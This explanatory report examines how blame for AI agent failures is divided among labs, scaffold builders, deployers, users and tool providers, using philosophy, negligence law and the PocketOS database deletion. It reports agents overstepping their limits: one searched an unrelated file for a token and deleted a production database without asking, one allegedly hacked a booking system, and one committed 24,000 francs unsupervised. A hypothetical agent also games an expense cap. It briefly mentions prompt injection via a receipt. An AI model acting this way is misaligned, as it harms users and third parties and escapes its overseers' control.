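# Who Is to Blame When an AI Agent Fails: The Lab, the Scaffold Builder or the User

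## Who takes part in an agent failure, and what does each party decide?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, carries out a task by operating other software. Agents write and run code, manage files, send messages and place orders. Several parties are usually involved. A company (the lab) trains the model, another company (the scaffold builder) may build the software through which the model acts, an organisation (the deployer) puts the agent to work, and someone (the user) gives it a task. When the agent deletes the wrong records or pays the wrong person, each party can point to a decision that another made. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, describes this as a case of the long-standing "many hands problem", in which several parties contribute to a harm and may each bear some of the responsibility.

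Dividing the blame starts with a question of fact, namely who decided what, and the answer depends on how an agent works.

### From an instruction to a tool call

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses the example of an employee who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent has to transcribe the photo of each receipt, pick out the amount and the vendor, assign a category and file the claim in the employer's expense system.

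The model takes in text and images and returns text, so it can read a receipt but cannot file one. The scaffold, which engineers also call the harness, is the software around the model that handles the rest of the task. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it broadly as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself. The scaffold supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the employee's request, such as to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. It connects the model to tools, in this case the photo folder, the shared drive and the expense system. It also holds credentials, the passwords or access keys for those services.

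When the employee types the request, the scaffold sends it to the model together with the system prompt and a list of the available tools. The model replies with text that proposes an action. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the model keeps no memory from one exchange to the next and that the scaffold determines whether and how to carry out what the reply recommends. The scaffold first looks up the permission for that action. In Anthropic's apps the user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent might read a calendar freely but need the user's approval before it sends an invitation. If the action is allowed or the user approves it, the scaffold calls the tool with the stored credential. The expense system separately checks what that credential permits, and its response goes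 back to the model, which proposes the next step.

In Anthropic's example, the expense system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap. Claude has no information about the cap, so it pauses and asks the employee whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. The employee agrees, and Claude reads the policy and continues.

The employee in this story chose the goal but almost none of the steps the agent took to reach it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the choice of goal "goal autonomy", which stays with the user, and the choice of how to reach it "solution autonomy", which the agent has. The user's instruction therefore does little to settle who is to blame when the agent fails.

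The three settings don't fully describe permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a grant, by which a user delegates part of their authority for a task under stated conditions, from an approval, an explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or widens the grant. The paper also separates the tools an agent can call from the actions it may take. For example, if the expense system lets the agent delete old claims and nothing in the scaffold prevents it, the agent can delete them even when the employee asked only for new claims and never authorised a deletion.

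User approval is also a weaker check in practice than in theory. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and its coding product now lets users approve a whole plan at the start. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also examines five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tend to offer automated AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users cannot always control these guardrails. The user therefore chooses how much autonomy the agent has, but only from the options the scaffold builder provides.

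In Anthropic's usage data, Claude pauses to check roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. These figures cover only the company's own product, but if they hold more widely, whether an agent stops in time on a hard task also depends a good deal on how the lab trained it.

### The parties and their decisions

The table below uses the same expense claim and adds the company whose service the agent acts on, the person who may try to hijack the agent, and whoever is harmed.

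| Party | In the expense claim | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Anthropic, as the trainer of Claude | How it trains the model, including when to stop and ask; what the model refuses by default; what the documentation discloses about known weaknesses |
| Scaffold builder | Anthropic again, as the maker of the app | The system prompt; which tools the agent can reach; which actions need confirmation; whether the agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off space where mistakes cannot reach real files |
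| Deployer | The employer | Which systems and data the agent may enter; who monitors its logs |
| User | The employee | The task and its wording; which credentials to hand over; the autonomy setting |
| Tool provider | The company that runs the expense software | What a credential permits; whether backups exist; whether a customer can undo an action |
| Attacker | Someone who hides an instruction in a receipt for the agent to follow (prompt injection) | Whether to attack, and what the hidden text demands |
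| Victim | The employer, if it pays a false claim, or a colleague whose data leak | Often nothing |

One party can hold several of these roles. Anthropic holds the first two. A programmer who writes a script around a rented model and runs it on a personal laptop is scaffold builder, deployer and user, and also the victim if the script wipes the disk. Several parties can also hold the same role. Reed and colleagues describe chains in which one firm after another adapts the same model. The names of the roles vary between authors. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for what this report calls the scaffold builder, whereas in the EU's AI Act the word means the organisation that puts the system to use.

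Knowledge is divided among the parties differently from decisions. According to Reed and colleagues, the lab knows its model's limitations and failure modes but not how people will use it. The firms that adapt the model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically able than the lab, though they work closest to the setting where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses that someone upstream has already found. Commercial confidentiality explains some of these gaps. In other cases nobody knew of the danger because it arose only when two firms' components were combined. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole regulatory burden on any one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the agent and give the other parties a share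 that reflects their contribution.

### Four meanings of "blame"

Suppose that instead of pausing at the hotel charge, the agent had split the night's bill into two claims, each under the cap, and the employer had paid both. People who disagree about who is to blame may be answering different questions.

The overpayment would not have happened without the employee's request, a model that proposed the split, a scaffold that carried it out and an expense system that accepted two claims for one night. In this loose sense, nearly everyone involved caused it. Burgess offers a stricter rule, the Downstream Principle, under which whoever receives an output and is free to refuse it is responsible for accepting it. Under this rule, the scaffold is responsible for acting on the model's suggestion, however bad the suggestion was, and the agent's owner is responsible through the scaffold. The tool provider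 is responsible for the access it allows, and the end user is responsible for relying on the chain at all.

The rule has the merit of following the real order of events. But it is hard on people downstream, because the freedom to refuse does little for someone who cannot recognise a bad output, and Reed and colleagues give good reasons to think that users often cannot. Burgess partly allows for this by accepting that proof of negligent policies could shift the balance of blame.

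A party that helped cause a harm deserves moral criticism only if, roughly, it had control over the harmful step, could have foreseen that kind of harm, and could have prevented it without an unreasonable burden. An employee who chose "always allow" to get an inflated bill past the finance department deserves criticism. One who chose it after the fortieth identical prompt deserves much less, and whoever designed the prompts may deserve some of the criticism instead.

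Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) describes liability as legal responsibility for harm, often with a duty to compensate the injured party or otherwise remedy the harm. That duty can fall on a party that behaved reasonably, under strict liability, which the law usually reserves for abnormally dangerous activities. In a similar example from English law, Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that a National Health Service hospital trust cannot escape its duty to patients by arguing that the defect in an AI tool was a developer's fault. Lawmakers may also consider future conduct when they choose who pays. *Governing AI Agents* gives liability two aims, to compensate the people an agent harms and to make those who build and run agents more careful.

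Finally, the duty to repair the fault falls on whoever can repair it. Only the lab can retrain the model. The scaffold builder can require confirmation before every submission, the expense company can reject duplicate claims, and the employer can revoke the agent's credential the same afternoon. A lab that could not have foreseen the split claim may deserve no criticism and owe no money but still have a duty to correct the model once it learns of the problem.

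### Why the agent cannot carry a share

The agent took the harmful step, but under the law of England and Wales it cannot be one of the responsible parties. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person, according to Whittaker, who supported the drafting as a member of the taskforce's expert group. No one can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI system's failures, in the way an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs even when the employer is not at fault. The employer may still be liable when a human employee acted wrongfully in using an AI system.

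The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have written this point into law, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives has passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The essay criticises these measures because none has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, but it accepts the worry behind them that companies might shift liability onto their software. Ohio's pending bill would bar AI systems from owning property and from bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

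Even without such laws, a judgment against an agent would be worthless, because the agent has no money to pay it. Any share of the loss assigned to the agent must therefore fall on a person or a company. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns, however, that the more people attribute independent agency to software, the more companies will try to limit their own liability for it.

A proposal in Delaware comes closest to an exception. An article in Fortune (2026), co-written by the state's Secretary of State, describes an "AIC", a company whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. Victims could sue the company in its own name. A single member, a person or another entity, would have to keep the company adequately funded, and would owe nothing further unless it failed to fund it or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*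 (Quinn, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the plan was still a draft that no one had introduced in the legislature. The money would still come from people under this plan, but the amount a victim could reach would change.

In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca sees two dangers in legal personhood for AI. Owners could split their business among many thinly funded entities, because each costs almost nothing to create. Since many of these entities would run on the same model, one defect could cause harm across all of them at once. The lab's incentives would then matter most, but Zucca argues that under current rules the lab bears only a small fraction of the harm its model's defects cause.

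Experts disagree about how well existing law can divide a loss among the human parties. The Taskforce was fairly confident that English law can largely deal with harm caused by AI without a special regime, according to the summary of its statement in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Whittaker adds that very few cases have reached the courts, and that highly autonomous systems and opaque decisions remain the hardest problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. They found that model developers, application builders, deployers and users all hold part of the responsibility, and that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, especially while companies keep much of their risk management private. They concluded that it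 remains uncertain whether existing liability law can cope with this, and the spread of agents that work with less human oversight adds to the doubt.

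## What do control, foreseeability and preventability require?

Control and foreseeability come from philosophers' accounts of when a person is responsible for an action. Preventability comes more from the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. In negligence cases, courts consider whether taking more care would have been worth the burden. All three are harder to apply when several parties contribute to what one agent does.

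### Control

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, calls an act voluntary when its "moving principle" lies in the person who acts and that person is aware of the particular circumstances. Someone carried off by the wind does not act voluntarily, because they contribute nothing. Sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm act voluntarily because they have the power to do it or not, even though they would never choose to do it in calm weather.

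Modern philosophers divide the requirements for moral responsibility into a control condition and a knowledge condition. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) says they usually regard each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. They disagree about how much control is enough. In *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Fischer (1999) distinguishes regulative control, which requires a real alternative, from guidance control, which does not. He imagines a voter, Jones, with a device in his brain that would force him to vote for Gore if he were about to choose Bush. Jones chooses Gore by himself, so the device never intervenes. Fischer holds Jones responsible for the vote, although he could not have voted otherwise. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) say that, as a first approximation, a person has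 guidance control over an action when it comes from their own decision-making mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons.

If responsibility requires alternatives, a user has an excuse when the app offered no safer setting. On Fischer's view, that excuses only a user who would have chosen the safer setting. A user who wanted the agent to run unsupervised, and would have chosen that even if a safer setting had been available, remains responsible for the choice.

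The philosophical debate, however, is about people's control over their own conduct, and when an agent fails, no person performs the harmful step directly. Control over that step can mean at least three things. The first is carrying it out, which the scaffold does under rules its builder wrote. The second is configuring the agent beforehand, through training, a system prompt or an autonomy setting. The third is being able to stop the step, as a tool provider can by refusing a request and a deployer can by revoking a credential. If a user lets an agent work overnight and it deletes a folder, the sleeping user could not have stopped it but did choose the autonomy setting the evening before. Aristotle made a similar point about a thrown stone, which the thrower cannot call back but could have chosen not to throw.

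Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, explains the legal test of control for people who give work to others. Someone who dictates the method of work is an employer and answers for the worker's wrongs, while someone who specifies only the result has hired an independent contractor and generally does not answer for the contractor's methods. Yao thinks that a user who gives an agent a goal and leaves it to find the means resembles the contractor's client. In one of his cases, from a March 2026 New York Times report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would look first to the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly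 given the agent general authority to make contracts. Yao would also treat a switch to autonomous mode as a recorded decision to relax control. That decision may increase an informed user's share of the fault, but it does not excuse a design that lets legally serious steps through unchecked.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, looks instead for the party with the greatest ability to influence the agent through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in an agent's development, that is usually the designer or trainer, but Lior expects this influence to shift towards the operator or owner as agents become common. The two tests can give different results, because a company that runs an agent every day and reads its logs, but never tells it how to do a task, has little control over the means but a great deal of influence.

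The victim may have none of these kinds of control. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who decides to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that an AI system is involved in their care.

### Foreseeability

Control does little to justify blame when the person had no idea what would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless he ignored a warning sign or threw away the instructions. Aristotle had already observed that lawmakers punish ignorance that comes from carelessness, on the ground that people have the power to take care. (Most philosophers treat knowledge as separate from control, but some regard it as part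 of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*.)

Some philosophers hold that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it resulted from something they knew was wrong, such as skipping the instructions despite knowing what might happen. This view would excuse many users who click past a warning without thinking. Negligence law is stricter, because the test is what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected, even if the defendant never thought of it.

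Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reported that a user in Australia had asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Almost anyone could have predicted that an agent would sometimes harm other people while pursuing its task. A specialist might have predicted that an agent would look for another way in if it found the booking page closed. Nobody could have predicted which flaw it would use or who would lose their place.

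Philosophers have the same dispute about John. Some hold that he must have believed Mary might break her arm, while others hold that he need only have believed someone might get hurt.

Lior argues that courts should use the general description. The paper divides AI failures into misuse, malfunction and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than those people gave it. Misuse and malfunction cause little difficulty, since existing law covers the deliberate wrongdoer and a malfunction usually does the kind of damage one would expect. Alignment failures are harder, because experts warn of them in general but can rarely predict which one will occur. Lior defends the general description partly on grounds of fairness, because companies know that the problem is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway, and partly on grounds of deterrence. If a victim had to show that someone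 could have predicted the exact failure, companies and users could always reply that no one could, and nobody would pay. Lior argues that existing American law allows this approach. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law, leaves the level of description to the "judgment and common sense" of judges and juries. A jury need not find that anyone could have foreseen how the damage came about, as long as it resulted from a general type of risk that a reasonable person would have guarded against.

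In reply to this argument, Yao accepts that general foreseeability helps to show that somebody owed a duty of care, but argues that it does not divide the fault among several parties. The lab, the builder and the user all know that an agent will sometimes take destructive actions, so the criterion applies equally to each of them. Yao would have a court find the harmful step in the agent's log and ask whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of ordinary means led from that goal to the step, whether the step was within the permissions granted, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

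Lior's argument still answers the defence that nobody could have known, which is its purpose in the paper. For dividing fault, the useful description of a failure is probably one just specific enough to suggest a precaution. If an agent deletes a live database while trying to clear an error, the lab might have foreseen that its model tends to delete things in its way. The builder might have foreseen that a delete command would run without a prompt, and the user that the credential opened the live database as well as the test copy. A party may have known one of these facts and had no means of learning the others.

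### Preventability

The best-known legal test of whether someone should have prevented a harm comes from an accident in New York Harbor. In January 1944 a tug, the Carroll, came to move a barge. A deckhand who worked for the tug's owner and a harbourmaster who worked for the company chartering the tug adjusted the mooring lines on a neighbouring row of six barges, and the row soon broke loose. One of these barges, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the accident.

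In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of a federal appeals court, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was also careless. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the loss if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. A party is careless if it omits a precaution for which

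B < P × L

One ought to take a precaution if it costs less than the loss one should expect without it. Hand held that it was fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours. An attendant could not have kept the row from breaking loose, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest about the lines. But he could have noticed the leak and called for help in time. The owner was therefore at fault for only part of the damage, and recovered in full for the collision but bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

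Hand also thought the owner should have expected other people to be careless, given the haste and bustle of a wartime harbour. Similarly, a scaffold builder can expect some users to approve prompts without reading them, and users can expect the model to make mistakes, so neither can assume that everyone else will take proper care.

The formula in its original form suits a precaution that removes the whole risk. When a precaution removes only part of the risk, its cost has to be compared with the reduction in expected loss. Guttel, Procaccia and Winter describe how courts make this comparison in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*. The victim names a precaution that the defendant did not take and must show that it would have saved more than it cost.

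For agents, every term in the comparison is open to dispute. A confirmation step may take the builder little effort to write, but it takes up users' time whenever it appears, so a calculation that omits this time understates the burden. Lior notes that there is no agreement on which precautions are available against AI harm, or on how likely and how severe the harm is, and concludes that ordinary negligence is for now a poor measure of liability. Courts may still have to use it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely under current law to hold its makers liable without fault. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

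The legal scholar Guido Calabresi is the main source of a different test, which economists of law call the cheapest cost avoider or least-cost avoider. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) defines this as the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Calabresi's test compares the parties with one another and places the loss on one of them, whereas Hand's test measures each party against its own precautions and can find several at fault or none.

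This test is ambiguous too. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa note that in the version in Hirschoff and Calabresi's *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), the relevant party is the one best placed to weigh the costs and benefits of a precaution, while in another version it is the one best placed to act on the result. With an agent these may be different parties, because the user knows what the data are worth but the builder can change the software for every customer at once.

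### Three precautions against one loss

An invented example shows how the two tests work when several parties could have acted. Suppose an agent that manages files causes an expected loss of $200 per customer per year. The user can narrow the agent's credential, which costs $50 in time and inconvenience and removes 90% of the risk. The builder can add a confirmation step for $5 and remove 80%. The lab can train the model to be more cautious for $1 and remove 30%. All costs are per customer per year.

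Each precaution easily passes the Hand test on its own. The user would save $180 by spending $50, the builder $160 by spending $5 and the lab $60 by spending $1. If all three did nothing, one could call all three careless. But the savings overlap, because more than one precaution could prevent the same accident. The table assumes that each precaution removes its percentage of the risk the others leave.

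| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Lab | $1 | $140 | $141 |
| User | $50 | $20 | $70 |
| User and lab | $51 | $14 | $65 |
| User and builder | $55 | $4 | $59 |
| All three | $56 | $2.80 | $58.80 |
| Builder | $5 | $40 | $45 |
| Builder and lab | $6 | $28 | $34 |

Once the builder has added the confirmation step, only $40 of expected loss remains. Narrowing the credential would then save $36 but cost $50, so the user's precaution no longer passes the test. The lab's precaution still passes because it saves $12 and costs $1. The total cost is lowest, at $34, when the builder and the lab act and the user doesn't narrow the credential.

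The cheapest cost avoider is hard to name in this example. The lab's precaution costs the least and saves the most per dollar, but most of the loss remains if only the lab acts. If only one party acts, it should be the builder, though that costs $11 more than having the lab act too. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa reserve the concept for accidents in which one party's care makes the other's pointless, as when either of two barges could change course to avoid a collision. The agent in the example is not such a case. Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the companies that host and deploy their models. With these figures, the builder would come before the lab, so the ranking has to depend on the costs in each case.

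Suppose that the builder left out the confirmation step, the user left the credential broad, and the agent deleted a customer's files. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, distinguish three ways of applying Hand's test, and the verdict on the user depends on which one a court applies. A court that considers the user's precaution in isolation will find the user careless, even if the builder had added the step. A court that takes the other parties' conduct as it was will find the user careless only because the step was missing. A court that assumes the others took proper care will not find the user careless, because with the step in place a narrower credential would not have been worth $50. The builder and the lab are careless under all three approaches if they do nothing.

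Feldman and Kim argue that Hand himself took the other parties' conduct as it was. He found both the tug's side and the barge owner careless, and in Feldman and Kim's model of the case he could not have done so if he had judged each by what the other ought to have done. This approach fits his remark about the haste of the harbour, but it demands a lot of the user, who has to notice what the others have failed to do. A user can see that a confirmation step is missing the first time the agent deletes something without asking, but has no comparable way to see that the lab skimped on training. It would be harsh to blame the user for not making up for that.

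Judging each party against what the others actually did can also excuse the wrong one. If the confirmation step cost $20 instead of $5, the cheapest arrangement would still be for the builder and the lab to act. But if a cautious user had already narrowed the credential, the step would save only $16, so the builder would not be careless for omitting it. Feldman and Kim construct a similar case, in which a victim's precaution excuses an injurer who could have prevented the accident more cheaply.

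The verdict also depends on how much the customer stands to lose. If the expected loss is $500 rather than $200, narrowing the credential would save the customer $63 even after the builder and the lab had acted, so the customer should spend the $50 to do it. The customer may be the only one who knows that the stakes are so high.

A user cannot tell whether safer training would cost the lab $1 or $100 per customer, although the discussion so far has assumed that the parties know one another's costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows the other's costs, both tend to spend too little on safety, because each pays for its own care but that care also lowers the other's risk of liability. They conclude that fining parties for breaking a safety rule, whether or not an accident follows, would give better incentives, although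 they admit that they are describing an ideal regulator.

Even when the builder and the lab do everything the test requires, an expected loss of $28 per customer remains, and neither is at fault. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* objects to this feature of Hand's formula, mainly on behalf of third parties who have no relationship with the company that harms them. A company that does not pay for the losses that remain after reasonable care has an incentive to do more of the risky activity than is good for society.

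One party's care can relieve another of a duty, as in the file example, but it can also create a duty when precautions work only in combination. Guttel and colleagues imagine two factories beside a lake, each of which could install a filter at a cost of 6 to help prevent contamination that would do damage of 10. If either factory's waste is enough to spoil the lake, protecting it takes both filters. Together they cost 12, which is more than the damage they would prevent, so neither factory is careless for going without. But once one factory has installed its filter, the other could prevent damage of 10 for 6, and it is careless if it doesn't. A confirmation step and a user's attention depend on each other in much the same way. Without the step, a user would have to watch the agent all day to catch one bad deletion, which is too much to ask. Once the builder has added the step, reading the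 prompt takes a few seconds and could prevent most of the loss, so a user who approves it without reading may be at fault, at least if prompts are rare enough for people to read them.

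## Who is to blame when an agent deletes data it could reach?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The database held the live records those firms were working from. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud host, stored the data. Anthropic was therefore the lab, Anysphere the scaffold builder and Railway the tool provider. PocketOS was the deployer, the user and one of the victims.

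Most of what the public knows comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Crane is hardly neutral, since his post argues against Cursor and Railway, but Railway has answered it in detail and the two accounts agree on the main events. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. Cursor and Anthropic had apparently not commented when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported the aftermath.

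### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system where programmers test changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the keys that let one program use another. It set out to fix the problem, without reporting it, by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. For that it needed an access token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.

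The agent then sent a single command to Railway's API, which other programs use to give the host instructions. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the production data and Railway's backups of it, so both were lost. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for anyone to notice and intervene.

The newest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

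By Sunday the data were back, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane had made contact. Crane says he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so the wait was much longer than the repair. (The "30 hours" in many reports is the time between the deletion and Crane's post. It does not measure how long the data were missing.)

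Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway let customers restrict a token's access, which affects the blame. Crane wrote that it did not, and that every token could do everything. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes, however, that Railway did not make it obvious which kind to choose, and that the easiest route gave the token more access than the work required.

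Even a narrower token, limited to the production environment, might have let the agent delete the production volume. PocketOS wanted the token for managing domains, presumably for its live service. Abdelwahab mentions no token limited to one kind of action, apart from the permissions that users grant to third-party apps.

Crane also believed the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The off-site copies were little help to the rental firms on Saturday, when Railway had still not told Crane whether it could recover anything.

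### What the agent's confession can prove

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle in its instructions. Crane treated the reply as a written confession, and the press repeated it widely.

The confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The scaffold sends the model Crane's question together with the record of the session, and the model writes a plausible reply. If the record includes the commands, the reply can describe them correctly. But the only record of why the model issued them is any reasoning it wrote out at the time, so the reasons it gives afterward are a reconstruction. *Nine Seconds to Wipeout* (Waldhauser, 2026) recommends that investigators rely instead on logs of tool calls, approvals and access rights.

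ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* is based on an interview in which Crane shared his screen. The interviewer asked him whether the confession came from the original session or from a new one he had opened afterwards. In a new session, the model might have had only Crane's description of events to interpret.

The wording of the confession also follows Crane's own rules. The project file he showed ServiceNow told the agent never to guess and never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. A model given those rules and asked why something went wrong is likely to answer in their terms. One rule the agent claimed to have broken covers destructive commands to git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the deletion was not a git command. More importantly, the passage Crane quotes does not mention the token, although the search for it made the deletion possible.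 Anyone relying on the confession would not think to ask why the token was in that file or why it could delete a volume.

ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, is inconsistent about whether to trust an agent's account of its own actions. It concludes that the model did not fail, partly because the model could state exactly what it had done wrong. It then warns that an agent's explanation may have no causal relationship to what happened. If the warning is right, the model's explanation can't show whether it failed.

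Researchers can sometimes get better evidence by examining a model's internals while it acts. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Mythos 5, reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that this kind of analysis indicates it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. That finding is about a different model, and only someone with access to the internals of Opus 4.6 could run the same analysis on Crane's session.

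### The missing safeguards

Several precautions could have prevented the deletion or made it much less harmful.

| Safeguard | Who could have supplied it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A model that stops and asks when its credentials fail | Anthropic | The agent looked for another credential |
| Confirmation before a destructive command | Cursor, and PocketOS through its settings | The command ran |
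| Production credentials out of the agent's reach | PocketOS | The token lay in a file the agent could read |
| A token limited to the job | Railway by offering one, PocketOS by choosing it | The token covered the whole account |
| A delay before the host erases a volume | Railway | Deletions through the API took effect at once |
| A recent backup stored elsewhere | PocketOS, or Railway as part of its service | PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old, and Crane did not know whether Railway could recover a newer one |

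A confirmation step only works if the agent cannot complete it. An agent that can send a deletion command can usually send a second command to confirm it, so Crane calls for approval through a separate route, such as a text message.

### Dividing the blame at PocketOS

Railway was in a good position to make the deletion harmless. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and Railway extended the same delay to its API within days of the incident. Because Railway had already built this precaution and could extend it so quickly, doing so probably cost little compared with the value of the data. (American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, though they may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible.) Railway could also foresee the danger. Crane points out that the company had promoted its connection for AI agents the day before, and Cooper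 told ABC that improvements were already in development.

In Railway's defence, the request carried a valid token, and customers' automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out their requests. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" granted a token with full permissions, but if Crane's account is right, nobody gave the agent the token. Most scripts would also have worked as well if the permanent deletion had been delayed, because a host can hide a volume while keeping its data. Crane's criticism of the agent connection is weaker, because the agent did not use that connection and Abdelwahab says it offers only a fixed set of tools and short-lived credentials.

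Many people blamed Crane. *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (2026) objects that he holds Cursor, Claude and Railway accountable but not himself. *Bad Vibes* (2026) asks what stopped him from building the restrictions himself. Several readers of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) also blamed PocketOS, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation traces the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. That judgment is too harsh if, as Crane says, PocketOS did not know that a token for managing domains could delete a database. He would be to blame for not knowing only if he had been careless, and Railway's own account of how it issued tokens partly supports him. A fairer complaint is that a software company should not leave any working credential in a file its agent can read, however limited the credential's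 access seems.

PocketOS has a weaker excuse for its backups. Hardware fails and employees delete things by mistake, so a company with live customers should keep a recent copy of its data somewhere else. PocketOS could have seen that without knowing anything about tokens or AI. Crane himself quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS was much like the barge owner in *Carroll Towing*, whose absent attendant could not have prevented the collision but could have prevented the sinking. A separate daily backup would not have stopped the agent, but it would have reduced the gap in the records from three months to a day. By that reasoning, PocketOS is at fault for much of the disruption, even if not for the deletion.

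PocketOS also owes the rental firms more than it can demand from its suppliers. The firms did not choose the agent or the host and could not stop either. They dealt with PocketOS, so it is reasonable for them to hold PocketOS responsible first, although the law may limit what they can recover for a purely financial loss.

Cursor was closest to the harmful step, because its software ran the command. Crane says Cursor's documentation described guardrails against commands that could alter or destroy production environments. He also cites a December 2025 case in which an agent kept running commands after being told to run nothing, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. Cursor could therefore foresee this kind of failure and had told customers that it guarded against it. It could also have checked for the command, which contained the word "volumeDelete".

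Cursor's best defence is that the agent used a general-purpose tool for sending web requests. Every online service has its own names for dangerous operations, and no filter will recognise them all. Asking users to approve every web request would catch more, but they would soon approve the prompts without reading them. Crane's post leaves out the autonomy setting, so nobody can yet determine Cursor's share of the blame with much confidence. Part of that share moves to PocketOS if he had switched off approvals, but it stays with Cursor if he had left Cursor's guardrails on and they failed.

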